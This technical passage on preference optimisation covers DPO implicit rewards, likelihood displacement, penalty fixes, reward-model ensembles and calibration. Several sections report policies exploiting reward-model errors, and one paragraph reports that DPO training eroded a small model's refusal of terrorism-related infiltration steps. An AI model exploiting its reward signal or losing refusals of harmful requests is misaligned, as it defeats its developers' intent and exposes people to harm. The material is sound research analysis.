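Each step raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the other's. The weight $\sigma(\cdot)$ is one half at the start, when all implicit rewards are zero, and shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. In an experiment without this weight, the model's summaries degenerated into the same word repeated.

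The main tests of DPO used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons.

As with reward models, a pair that people have judged only once has no finite best gap, so the policy can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. A larger $\beta$ slows this but does not stop it. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing remedy, conservative DPO, which treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best gap is log 9, or about 2.2.

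### One reward in every equivalence class

DPO can learn a reward function from every equivalence class, even though a policy's probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) > 0$ for every prompt and answer and that $\beta > 0$. Then Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues shows that every class contains a reward function of the form $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for some policy $\pi$.

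To prove it, take any reward function $r$ in the class, and let $\pi_r$ be its best policy. Subtract the normalising term:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The subtracted amount depends only on the prompt, so $r'$ is in the same class as $r$. The rearranged formula gives $r'(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is the required form.

The class contains only one such function. Suppose that two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both give rewards of this form in the same class, so that their rewards differ by some $f(x)$:

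$$\beta \log\frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + f(x)$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives $\pi'(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both policies sum to one over all answers, so $e^{f(x)/\beta} = 1$ and $f(x) = 0$. The two rewards are therefore equal, and so are the policies.

In the example, $\beta \log Z(x) = \log 2.793 = 1.027$, and the selected rewards are 0.973, −0.027 and −1.027. Starting from rewards of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three numbers, because $\beta \log Z(x)$ would also rise by 10. An implicit reward of zero means only that the policy gives the answer the same probability as the reference policy does, not that the answer is average or acceptable.

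The selected level also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the selected rewards for the same comparisons are 1.139, 0.139 and −0.861. A developer who compares implicit rewards from two DPO runs with different settings is therefore comparing rewards set at different levels.

The reference policy must give every response a positive probability. Suppose it gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The best policy would then give them 0.644, 0.356 and 0, whether C's reward was 0 or 100. Comparisons with C could distinguish those two rewards, but no policy could represent the difference, because the log ratio for C is undefined. Language models usually satisfy this assumption, since they give every token a positive probability, though it may be extremely small.

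The proof also assumes that rewards are finite, that the sum $Z(x)$ is finite, and that the policy can be any probability distribution. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a neural network has a limited number of parameters and shares them across all prompts and answers. The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that a particular network can represent it or that training will find it.

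### Leaving out the reference policy

Another way to choose one reward from each class is to make the reward a plain log-probability. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, prove that every class contains a reward function of this form:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}}$$

The denominator depends only on the prompt, so this too shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, which are the logarithms of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

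These three probabilities belong to $\pi_r$, a language model that GenARM trains so that its log-probabilities serve as rewards. To write answers, GenARM combines $\pi_r$ with a separate base model that stays frozen. If we multiply $\pi_r$ by the base probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and rescale, we get 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179, the same best policy as before.

This choice of level lets the reward model score each possible next token while the base model is writing, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. An ordinary reward model learns to score only complete answers. When Xu and colleagues compared methods with 7-billion-parameter models, GenARM took 7.3 seconds to write 128 tokens, while a method that drafted a continuation for each candidate token took 130.5 seconds. GPT-4 judged GenARM and DPO about equally good on 300 prompts, preferring GenARM's answer 48.0%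 of the time and DPO's 45.1%. However, GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, so whole answers generally don't get exactly the probabilities in the theoretical formula.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, study what happens when the policy itself has no reference. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability:

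$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The best policy is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$, so $r(x,y) = \alpha \log \pi^*(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is now the sum of $e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$ over all $y$. The second term cancels from comparisons as it does in DPO, and the same proof shows that each class contains exactly one reward of the form $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)$. With $\alpha = 1$, this reward function is the same as GenARM's, but 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are now the policy's own probabilities, and C's probability of 0.5 under the reference policy no longer affects them.

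Using a reference policy also keeps $Z(x)$ finite whenever the rewards are bounded. Without one, $Z(x)$ is infinite if the rewards are bounded and there are infinitely many possible answers, so the theorem needs either a limit on answer length or rewards that fall fast enough as answers get longer.

Çağatan and Akgün use this derivation to explain SimPO, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a reference policy. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the answer's length and requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by a fixed margin, but Çağatan and Akgün stress that neither addition follows from the derivation.

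They then tested the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, on Reddit summaries, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty was stable, all the models with an entropy bonus quickly *overoptimised*, exploiting errors in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point with any of six bonus sizes, even at learning rates ten and twenty times lower. Each setting had only one run, but the proposed explanation is plausible. As the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus gives an answer more reward the rarer it becomes.

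### How a preferred answer can become rarer

Theorem 1 fixes the level of the rewards, but it cannot determine differences between rewards that the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose people compare only A and B, and A wins 73.1% of the time. Both trained policies below have an implicit reward gap of 1 between A and B, so they have the same DPO loss of 0.582.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
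| Reference | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Best for rewards 2, 1, 0 | 0.529 | 0.292 | 0.179 |
| Best for rewards 2, 1, 3.33 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 0.859 |

In the last row, A is less than half as probable as it was before training, although people preferred it. The loss depends only on the ratio between A's probability and B's, so both can fall together. C is a separate component of the comparison graph, so the comparisons leave two constants free. The probabilities must add up to one, which fixes the overall level but not the gap between C and the other two answers.

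Researchers call a fall in the preferred answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. It is sometimes the right outcome. If C's true reward is 3.33, the policy in the last row is the best one, and training should make both A and B rarer. If C's true reward is 0, the same policy is a serious failure. The comparisons of A and B fit both rewards for C equally well, so when the preferred answer's probability falls, it is worth checking which answers have become more common.

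#### What decides where training ends

All policies along a line are equally good under the loss, and the policy's parameters and the optimiser determine which one training reaches. Suppose first that the policy has a separate logit for each answer and that training starts from the reference. Each gradient step raises A's logit by as much as it lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Training ends with probabilities of 0.326 for A, 0.180 for B and 0.494 for C. A's probability rises at every step, so displacement cannot happen in this case.

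Language models share parameters between answers, and this can reverse the result. Suppose the policy can adjust only a weight $\theta$ on the number of emoji, with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \times \text{emoji}}$. A has one emoji, B has none and C has three. The best fit is $\theta = 1$, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.050, 0.028 and 0.923, so the policy usually writes C even though it was trained to prefer A to B.

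*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect in a real model. One gradient step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It had almost no effect on unrelated answers, but it also made answers similar in meaning to the preferred one more likely. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it may cause displacement when many pairs interact, though a single-step experiment cannot establish this. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work that links displacement to pairs whose two answers are similar by the model's own measures.

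The same paper describes a case from Razin and colleagues. Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, at first refused to give steps a terrorist organisation could take to infiltrate a government agency. DPO training could make it comply, because displacement moved probability away from refusals.

The implicit reward is also asymmetric because it has an upper bound but no lower bound. An answer's probability cannot exceed one, so its log ratio cannot exceed $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. If $\beta = 0.01$ and training aims for a reward gap of 1, the log ratios of the preferred and rejected answers must differ by 100. If the preferred answer's reference probability is $e^{-50}$, its log ratio can be at most 50, so the rejected answer must become at least $e^{50}$ times less likely than it was under the reference policy. When $\beta$ is small, much of the gap therefore has to come from making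 rejected answers less likely, which can also make preferred answers less likely because they share parameters.

#### Experiments on falling probabilities

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) measured displacement directly by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of Reddit summaries. They trained for four epochs (passes through the data) with $\beta = 0.01$, and after each epoch computed the log ratio of every preferred summary in the training set. Of the preferred summaries that became less probable in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable again in each of the next three.

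They also asked GPT-4 to compare the trained models' summaries of 512 new posts with the original model's. The table gives each trained model's win rate in percent. SquaredPO is their own fix, and χPO is an earlier method in which a stricter penalty takes over part of the KL penalty's role.

| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
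| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

DPO's summaries got much worse while the preferred summaries' probabilities kept falling. The falling probabilities may not have caused the decline, since long training on the same pairs can also do damage in other ways. The result comes from one model and one dataset, though additional displacement tests used a second model and a second dataset.

Methods without a reference policy show a similar pattern. Çağatan and Akgün trained a 1-billion-parameter model with SimPO on Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well for DPO, the model overoptimised at every margin they tried. The probabilities of the training answers fell drastically, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO performed much better at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

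Displacement also occurs when models answer questions about images. In *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of preferred answers under DPO rose briefly, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps. The implicit reward of rejected answers also fell, but the gap between the two still grew, so a developer who watched only the loss or the ranking accuracy would have missed the decline.

### Repairs that anchor the probabilities

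The most direct repair is to add a condition on the absolute probabilities. Asadi and colleagues point out that fitting a pair gives one equation for two unknown probabilities, and they add a second:

$$\varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) = \varphi\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\varphi$ is any strictly increasing or decreasing function. The right side is fixed, so the two probabilities cannot both rise or both fall. Asadi and colleagues prove that a policy that fits the pair and meets this condition must make the preferred answer more probable than it is under the reference, and the rejected answer less probable.

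One of their choices is $\varphi = \log$, which makes the two log ratios sum to zero. In the example, A's log ratio becomes 0.5 and B's becomes −0.5, so the policy's probabilities are 0.330, 0.182 and 0.488. In practice, they add the deviation from the condition to the loss as a penalty. They report better results than plain DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions, with models of up to 13 billion parameters and two datasets.

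With a squared penalty, this applies to implicit rewards the same idea as the penalty on pair sums that Eisenstein and colleagues use for reward models. It therefore has the same weakness: when people compare three or more answers to a prompt, it shrinks gaps that the comparisons determine. The condition can also be impossible to meet. If A and B have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, log ratios of 0.5 and −0.5 would require probabilities of 0.989 and 0.182, which add up to more than one. This problem is unlikely with long answers because their probabilities are tiny.

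More fundamentally, the condition is an assumption and adds no evidence. In the example, it leaves C's probability near 0.5, but the best probability is 0.179 if C's reward is 0 and 0.859 if C's reward is 3.33. The condition prevents a collapse, but it does not find the best policy in either case.

#### Changing the penalty

Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the form of the KL penalty. With $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the KL divergence is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, t \log t$ over all answers. The function $t \log t$ is smallest at $t = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, not at $t = 1$, where the policy matches the reference. When the sum covers every answer, the total is still smallest when the policy equals the reference, because the probabilities must add up to one.

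But they prove that the DPO loss also fits a different training problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Suppose A and B are in the dataset, with rewards of 2 and 1, and C is outside it, with a reward of 2. Under the full KL penalty, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.247, slightly more than the reference does. With the penalty on A and B alone, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.074, 0.041 and 0.886. A has fallen to 37% of its reference probability, but the implied reward gap between A and B is still 1. They show that every answer in the dataset falls at least this far whenever some answer outside it has an equal or higher reward. The proof shows that the DPO loss cannot rule out such a policy, but not that DPO training reaches one.

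SquaredPO replaces $t \log t$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is smallest at $t = 1$. The implicit reward changes from $\beta \log t$ to $(\beta/t) \log t$. If a preferred answer's probability falls to half its reference value, the effective $\beta$ doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference.

Preferred summaries still became less probable under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO, and the extreme falls disappeared. Of the summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 4.21% became less probable in every later epoch, compared with 99.63% for DPO. SquaredPO's win rate stayed at about 51% over four epochs, so it preserved the original model's quality without clearly improving on it. DPO did at least as well after one epoch, which suggests that stopping early would have avoided most of the damage in this experiment. The two methods also had nearly equal scores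 on general benchmarks after one epoch, for example 7.925 for DPO and 7.924 for SquaredPO on MT-Bench. The researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

The function $(\log t)/t$ in SquaredPO's formula rises only until $t = e$ and then falls, so an answer that has become twice as probable gets the same implicit reward as one that has become four times as probable. The implicit reward therefore no longer ranks answers by how much training has raised their probability. Pipano and colleagues prove that a minimum at $t \ge 1$ is necessary to prevent displacement in their setting, but they have not shown that it is sufficient.

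*ACPO* holds the preferred answer's implicit reward roughly steady and widens the gap mostly by lowering the rejected answer's. In its experiments, the preferred answers' implicit reward rose by about 8.5 and then stayed level. This shows that the method controls the quantity it targets, which is weaker evidence for the method than better answers would be. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a *bilevel* method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another.

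#### Comparing the missing answers

A developer needs further comparisons to learn how good C is, because none of these repairs provides that information. The policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179 predicts that A beats C 88.1% of the time, while the policy that gives them 0.091, 0.050 and 0.859 predicts 20.9%. Twenty comparisons of A with C would almost always be enough to decide between the two policies. With enough such comparisons, all three answers belong to one component, and the DPO loss has a single best policy.

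A developer can't compare every possible answer, but can sample new answers from the partly trained policy and ask people to compare them with answers already in the dataset. If training has made the policy write C often, C will soon appear in the samples.

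## Comparing scores across prompts and reward models

Shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount does not change the best policy under standard reinforcement learning or DPO. But developers also use reward models to filter training data, find prompts that a policy answers badly, and combine scores from several models, and a shift can change the results of some of these uses.

### A test for any use of a reward model

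One way to test a procedure that uses reward scores is to add a different constant to the scores for each prompt, repeat the procedure, and see whether any decision changes. With several reward models, the test uses a different constant for each combination of model and prompt. A decision that changes depends on something that comparisons of answers to the same prompt cannot determine.

| Use of the scores | Can a shift change the decision? | Reason |
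|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection for one prompt | No | All n scores change equally |
| Accuracy on pairs | No | Both scores change equally |
| Keeping answers above a fixed threshold | Yes | All of a prompt's answers can cross the threshold |
| Ranking prompts by average score | Yes | Each prompt's average changes by a different amount |
| Comparing two policies' average scores on the same prompts | No | Both averages change equally |
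| Averaging several models, then choosing an answer | No | Every answer's average changes equally |
| Taking the minimum over several models, then choosing an answer | Yes | A different model can supply the minimum |

A developer can run this test in code with random constants about as large as the spread of the scores. A decision that passes may still be wrong, because the reward gaps may be wrong.

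Suppose a developer keeps only answers that score above 0. If one prompt's answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and another's have rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the developer keeps two answers to the first prompt and one to the second. Adding 10 to the first prompt's rewards and subtracting 3 from the second's fits the comparisons equally well, but the developer then keeps every answer to the first prompt and none to the second. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also argues that because Bradley-Terry scores reflect relative preference, it is hard to find a threshold that reliably separates good answers from bad ones.

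A fixed threshold may still work because a reward model shares parameters across prompts. If it has learned that people prefer accurate answers, it may give every answer to a prompt a high score when all of them are accurate. Developers cannot confirm this from comparisons, so they should have people label answers to many prompts as acceptable or unacceptable and check the threshold against those labels.

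A threshold can be set on the reward gap between an answer and a reference answer to the same prompt, because shifting all rewards for that prompt equally doesn't change the gap. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of at least 1 means people would choose the answer over the reference at least 73.1% of the time. But if the reference is bad, an answer can meet this threshold and still be bad.

### Minimums, medians and averages

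Taking the minimum score over several reward models seems cautious, because an answer then needs a high score from every model. Suppose Model 1 scores answers A and B at 2 and 0, and Model 2 scores them at 0 and 1. Both answers then have a minimum score of 0.

| Change | Model 1: A, B | Model 2: A, B | Minimum: A, B | Average: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| Add 5 to Model 1 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3.5, 3 |
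| Add 5 to Model 2 | 2, 0 | 5, 6 | 2, 0 | 3.5, 3 |

The minimum favours B after the shift to Model 1 and A after the shift to Model 2, because in each case it is the score from the model with the lower level. The average favours A by 0.5 in every row.

Subtracting the standard deviation from the average is another cautious rule with the same problem. With two models, the result equals the minimum if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of models. The median fails too. If a third model gives A and B scores of 1 and 0, the medians are 1 and 0, so A wins. Adding 10 to Model 1 and subtracting 10 from the third model changes the medians to 0 and 1, so B wins, although two of the three models still score A higher.

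Centring the scores makes the minimum reproducible, but the choice of zero point can still determine which answer wins. A has the higher minimum if each model's two scores are shifted to average zero, but B does if the scores are shifted so that B gets zero under both models. Using a reference answer as the zero point at least gives the minimum a clear meaning, because another answer then wins only if every model scores it above the reference. This rule is sensible when the reference is a safe default.

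Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change which response has the higher average, but rescaling them can. Tripling Model 2's scores changes the averages to 1 for A and 1.5 for B, which reverses the choice. Bradley-Terry measures gaps between scores relative to the noise in people's choices, so a model trained on careful annotators' choices will tend to have larger gaps, and more influence on the average, than one trained on careless annotators' choices.

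### What reward-model ensembles achieved

A policy can exploit the errors of a single reward model, so combining several might help if they make different errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with T5 language models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They built two kinds of five-model ensemble. A *pretrain ensemble* combined models from different pretraining runs, while a *finetune ensemble* combined models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning. For the models trained on comparisons, they made score levels comparable across models by penalizing the sum of the two scores in each pair.

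On ordinary test pairs, the reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change which answer scores highest, so these differences must come from different reward gaps between answers.

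Ensembles of reward models selected better answers than single reward models. On Reddit summaries, with the largest models and a still larger T5 reward model as judge, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Answers chosen by averaging the scores within an ensemble won 87.3% of the time for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble. Averaging usually matched or nearly matched the best alternative rule for combining scores, while taking the minimum score was worse overall. The more cautious rules did slightly better than averaging only with the smaller models on summaries.

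In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores sometimes fell even as the policy's training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with pretrain ensembles. It happened more often when a separate language model, PaLM 2, judged the answers instead, perhaps because the T5 judge had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles.

Ensembles also failed when all their members shared an error. After training with an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of those in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Changing the levels could not have prevented this, because every member scored these answers high relative to the alternatives.

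These experiments date from 2023. Eisenstein and colleagues cite later work that makes ensembles more efficient by training small additions to one shared model or by averaging the weights of several models. But that work covers only models that share a pretraining run, which were less diverse in their own tests than models pretrained separately.

### Centring rewards before combining them

A developer may want answers that are both helpful and harmless, with a separate reward model for each property. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, subtract a reference reward and then apply the logarithm of the logistic function:

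$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

When $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, $u$ is the log-probability that people prefer $y$ to that answer. A shift that depends only on the prompt changes both rewards by the same amount, so $u$ stays the same.

To score an answer on several properties, Wang and colleagues add its transformed rewards. If judgments of different properties are independent given the prompt and answer, the sum is the log-probability that the answer beats the reference on every property. In one of their examples, the first answer beats each of two references 90% of the time, so both its reward gaps are 2.197. The second beats one reference 45% of the time and the other 99%, so its gaps are −0.201 and 4.595. Both pairs of gaps add up to 4.39, so adding raw rewards ranks the answers equally. But the first answer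 has an 81% chance of beating both references and the second has a 45% chance, so the transformed sum is higher for the first.

The transformation also limits the benefit of very high scores. Suppose two answers beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and equal probabilities under the reference policy, training on raw rewards makes the better answer about ten times as probable as the other, while training on transformed rewards makes it only about 1% more probable. Reward models are unlikely to distinguish such answers reliably, so the transformation reduces what the policy can gain by exploiting their errors.

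#### Choosing the reference

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting policy and trained a model to predict the 85th percentile of their rewards. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt raises the percentile by the same constant, just as it raises a single answer's reward, so the percentile also passes the shift test. But the percentile is easy to meet on prompts where the starting policy writes badly. Using a refusal assumes that refusing is harmless enough on every prompt, which may be false when someone asks for urgent medical help.

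Wang and colleagues found that the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the starting policy they tested. This held for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with both a T5 reward model and PaLM 2 as judges. Policies trained on the transformed reward also used fewer lists and told people to consult a professional less often. To score the two properties together, they counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both. The sum of transformed rewards did better on this measure than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, in both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. The reward models were small, with 220 million parameters, and automatic judges did the scoring.

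Neither step helped on its own. As expected, subtracting the reference reward did not change the results of reinforcement learning, because the best policy does not depend on the overall level of the rewards. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero on every prompt made the results worse. The example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, reference probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\beta = 1$ shows why.

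| Rewards before the log-sigmoid | Best probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.273, 0.340, 0.387 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.529, 0.292, 0.179 |

When the rewards for a prompt are all high, the transformation removes almost all the differences between them, so the best policy is nearly the reference policy. When the rewards are low, it leaves the differences almost unchanged. If reward levels vary between prompts, training therefore improves the answers to some prompts and barely changes the answers to others, for no good reason.

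### Calibrated choices and absolute quality

A reward model is *calibrated* on pairs if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Among pairs where it gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, that answer should win 70% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, extend this idea to full rankings, rankings of a few selected items, and the top few places of a ranking. They prove that a model calibrated on full rankings is also calibrated in the other ways, but a model calibrated on pairs can still be miscalibrated on full rankings.

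On a popular benchmark, reward models' calibration correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with their accuracy. The two can differ because doubling every reward leaves accuracy unchanged but makes a calibrated model overconfident.

A prompt-only shift changes neither accuracy nor calibration, so a perfectly calibrated reward model can have any level on any prompt. For example, if both answers to a medical question are dangerous but one is slightly less so, the model may correctly predict that people choose the less dangerous answer 73.1% of the time and still give it a score of 12. Thies and colleagues remove the level from their Plackett-Luce models by requiring the strengths of the items in each ranking problem to add up to one.

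A model can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on particular kinds of prompts. Suppose it predicts a 70% win for one answer in each of 1,000 pairs of poems and 1,000 pairs of programs. If the favoured poems win 60% of the time and the favoured programs 80%, its 70% prediction is right on average, but it is overconfident about poems and underconfident about programs. A developer who relies on the probabilities for one type of prompt should check calibration on that type.

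Thies and colleagues also describe work that calibrates an ensemble to disagreement among people. One way is to match the share of models that score an answer higher to the share of people who prefer it. The share of models depends only on the order of each model's own scores, so this use of an ensemble passes the shift test.

### What extra data can determine

To learn the level itself, a developer needs another kind of data. Each kind below requires an assumption beyond the usual model of comparisons.

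| Extra data | What remains free | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between prompts | One constant for all prompts | People can judge answers to different prompts on one scale |
| Acceptable-or-not labels | Nothing, once the border of acceptability is zero | The border is the same for every prompt |
| Absolute ratings | Nothing, once the rating scale sets the zero and the units | Raters use the scale in the same way for every prompt |
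| Labels for two quality thresholds | Nothing, even if the noise differs between answers | Both thresholds are the same for every prompt, and the noise is Gaussian |
| Rating gaps within pairs | One constant for each prompt | The rating gaps approximate the reward gaps |

#### Comparisons between prompts

Suppose a person sees answer $y_1$ to prompt $x_1$ and answer $y_2$ to prompt $x_2$, and chooses the better answer to its own prompt. If the choice follows Bradley-Terry, its probability is

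$$P\big((x_1,y_1) \succ (x_2,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big)$$

Adding a shift $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes the reward gap between an answer to $x_1$ and an answer to $x_2$ by $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$. If chains of comparisons connect all the prompts, the comparison probabilities stay the same only when $f$ is constant. For a thousand prompts, if comparisons already connect the answers to each prompt, 999 well-chosen comparisons between prompts can reduce the thousand free constants to one.

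In the filtering example above, the best answer to the first prompt scores 2 and the best answer to the second scores 0.5. With these rewards, people should prefer the first answer 81.8% of the time. With the shifted rewards of 12 and −2.5, they should prefer it almost every time, so a few dozen comparisons would distinguish the two reward functions.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends comparing answers across prompts for another reason. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes it easier to label the better one correctly. Suppose the rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' averages also vary with a standard deviation of 1. Under Bradley-Terry, people would choose the answer with the higher reward 72.5% of the time for random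 pairs from one prompt and 77.8% for random pairs from different prompts. The paper also proves that, for a broad family of symmetric, single-peaked reward distributions, comparisons between prompts are on average at least as accurate as comparisons within one prompt.

More accurate labels are not always more useful. If one prompt is much easier than another, people may nearly always prefer the answer to the easier prompt, which gives little information about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Sun and colleagues therefore tested how comparisons across prompts affect the final choice of answers. They used three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each, with prompts from datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each training run, they generated 40,000 noisy comparisons using an existing reward model, which they treated as the true reward.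 They then used the trained reward models to choose the best of 500 answers.

Training on comparisons of answers to different prompts led to better choices than training on comparisons of answers to the same prompt. The advantage was large when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when they were the best and worst of ten. Randomly sampled pairs had average reward differences close to those of the similar pairs, so the advantage could matter in practice.

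These gains do not show that the trained models learned the right levels, because choosing among answers to one prompt does not depend on the level. If the model that supplied the labels had learned only from comparisons within prompts, its training data also did not determine the levels that its cross-prompt labels depend on.

The labels came from a reward model, so it remains unclear whether people can compare answers to different prompts. The question of whether a poem about autumn is better than a fix for a computer program has at least two interpretations. A person might choose the answer closer to the best possible answer to its prompt, or the one more useful to the person who asked. These interpretations imply different reward levels. People may also judge the prompts instead of the answers, for example by marking down every answer to an unpleasant question. Each comparison also requires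 reading two prompts.

A small trial could check whether people's answers are at least consistent. If A beats B 73.1% of the time on one prompt, and B beats D, an answer to another prompt, 62.2% of the time, A should beat D 81.8% of the time. A clear departure from 81.8% would mean a single reward scale doesn't describe these choices, though agreement wouldn't show which interpretation people had used.

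#### Acceptable-or-not labels

A developer can instead ask whether each answer is acceptable. A simple model gives

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - \tau\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the border of acceptability, the same for every prompt. Setting $\tau = 0$ fixes the level. If comparisons have already determined the gaps between A, B and C, labels for just one of them are enough. For example, if people accept B 73.1% of the time, its reward is 1, and the known gaps then give A a reward of 2 and C a reward of 0. With 100 labels for B, the standard error of the level would be about 0.23.

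A reward threshold now corresponds to a probability of acceptance. For example, a threshold of log 9, or about 2.2, keeps the answers that people would accept more than 90% of the time. The formula assumes that judgments of acceptability are as noisy as comparisons. If they aren't, the developer has to estimate a separate scale for them, which requires labels for at least two answers with different rewards.

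*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses answers labelled "good", "normal" or "bad". During training, Region Flooding Tuning concentrates the model's probability on the range of ratings that matches each answer's label. The method can mix labelled answers with ordinary comparisons, so developers don't have to label the whole dataset.

The reported gain in average accuracy from this step was only 0.3 to 1.0 points on three benchmarks, across models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. When the average includes RewardBench, which the paper sets aside because of known data contamination, three of the four models became slightly worse. But accuracy cannot measure whether the labels fixed the level. The paper also reports that its score distributions reflect absolute quality, which is more relevant to anyone who wants to use a threshold.

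#### Two thresholds

One threshold is not enough if the noise differs between answers. In a Gaussian reward model, where each answer has an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, the chance of exceeding a threshold $\tau$ is $\Phi\big((r-\tau)/s\big)$, so one threshold determines only the ratio. Fang and colleagues therefore use two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that an answer exceeds them, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

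$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

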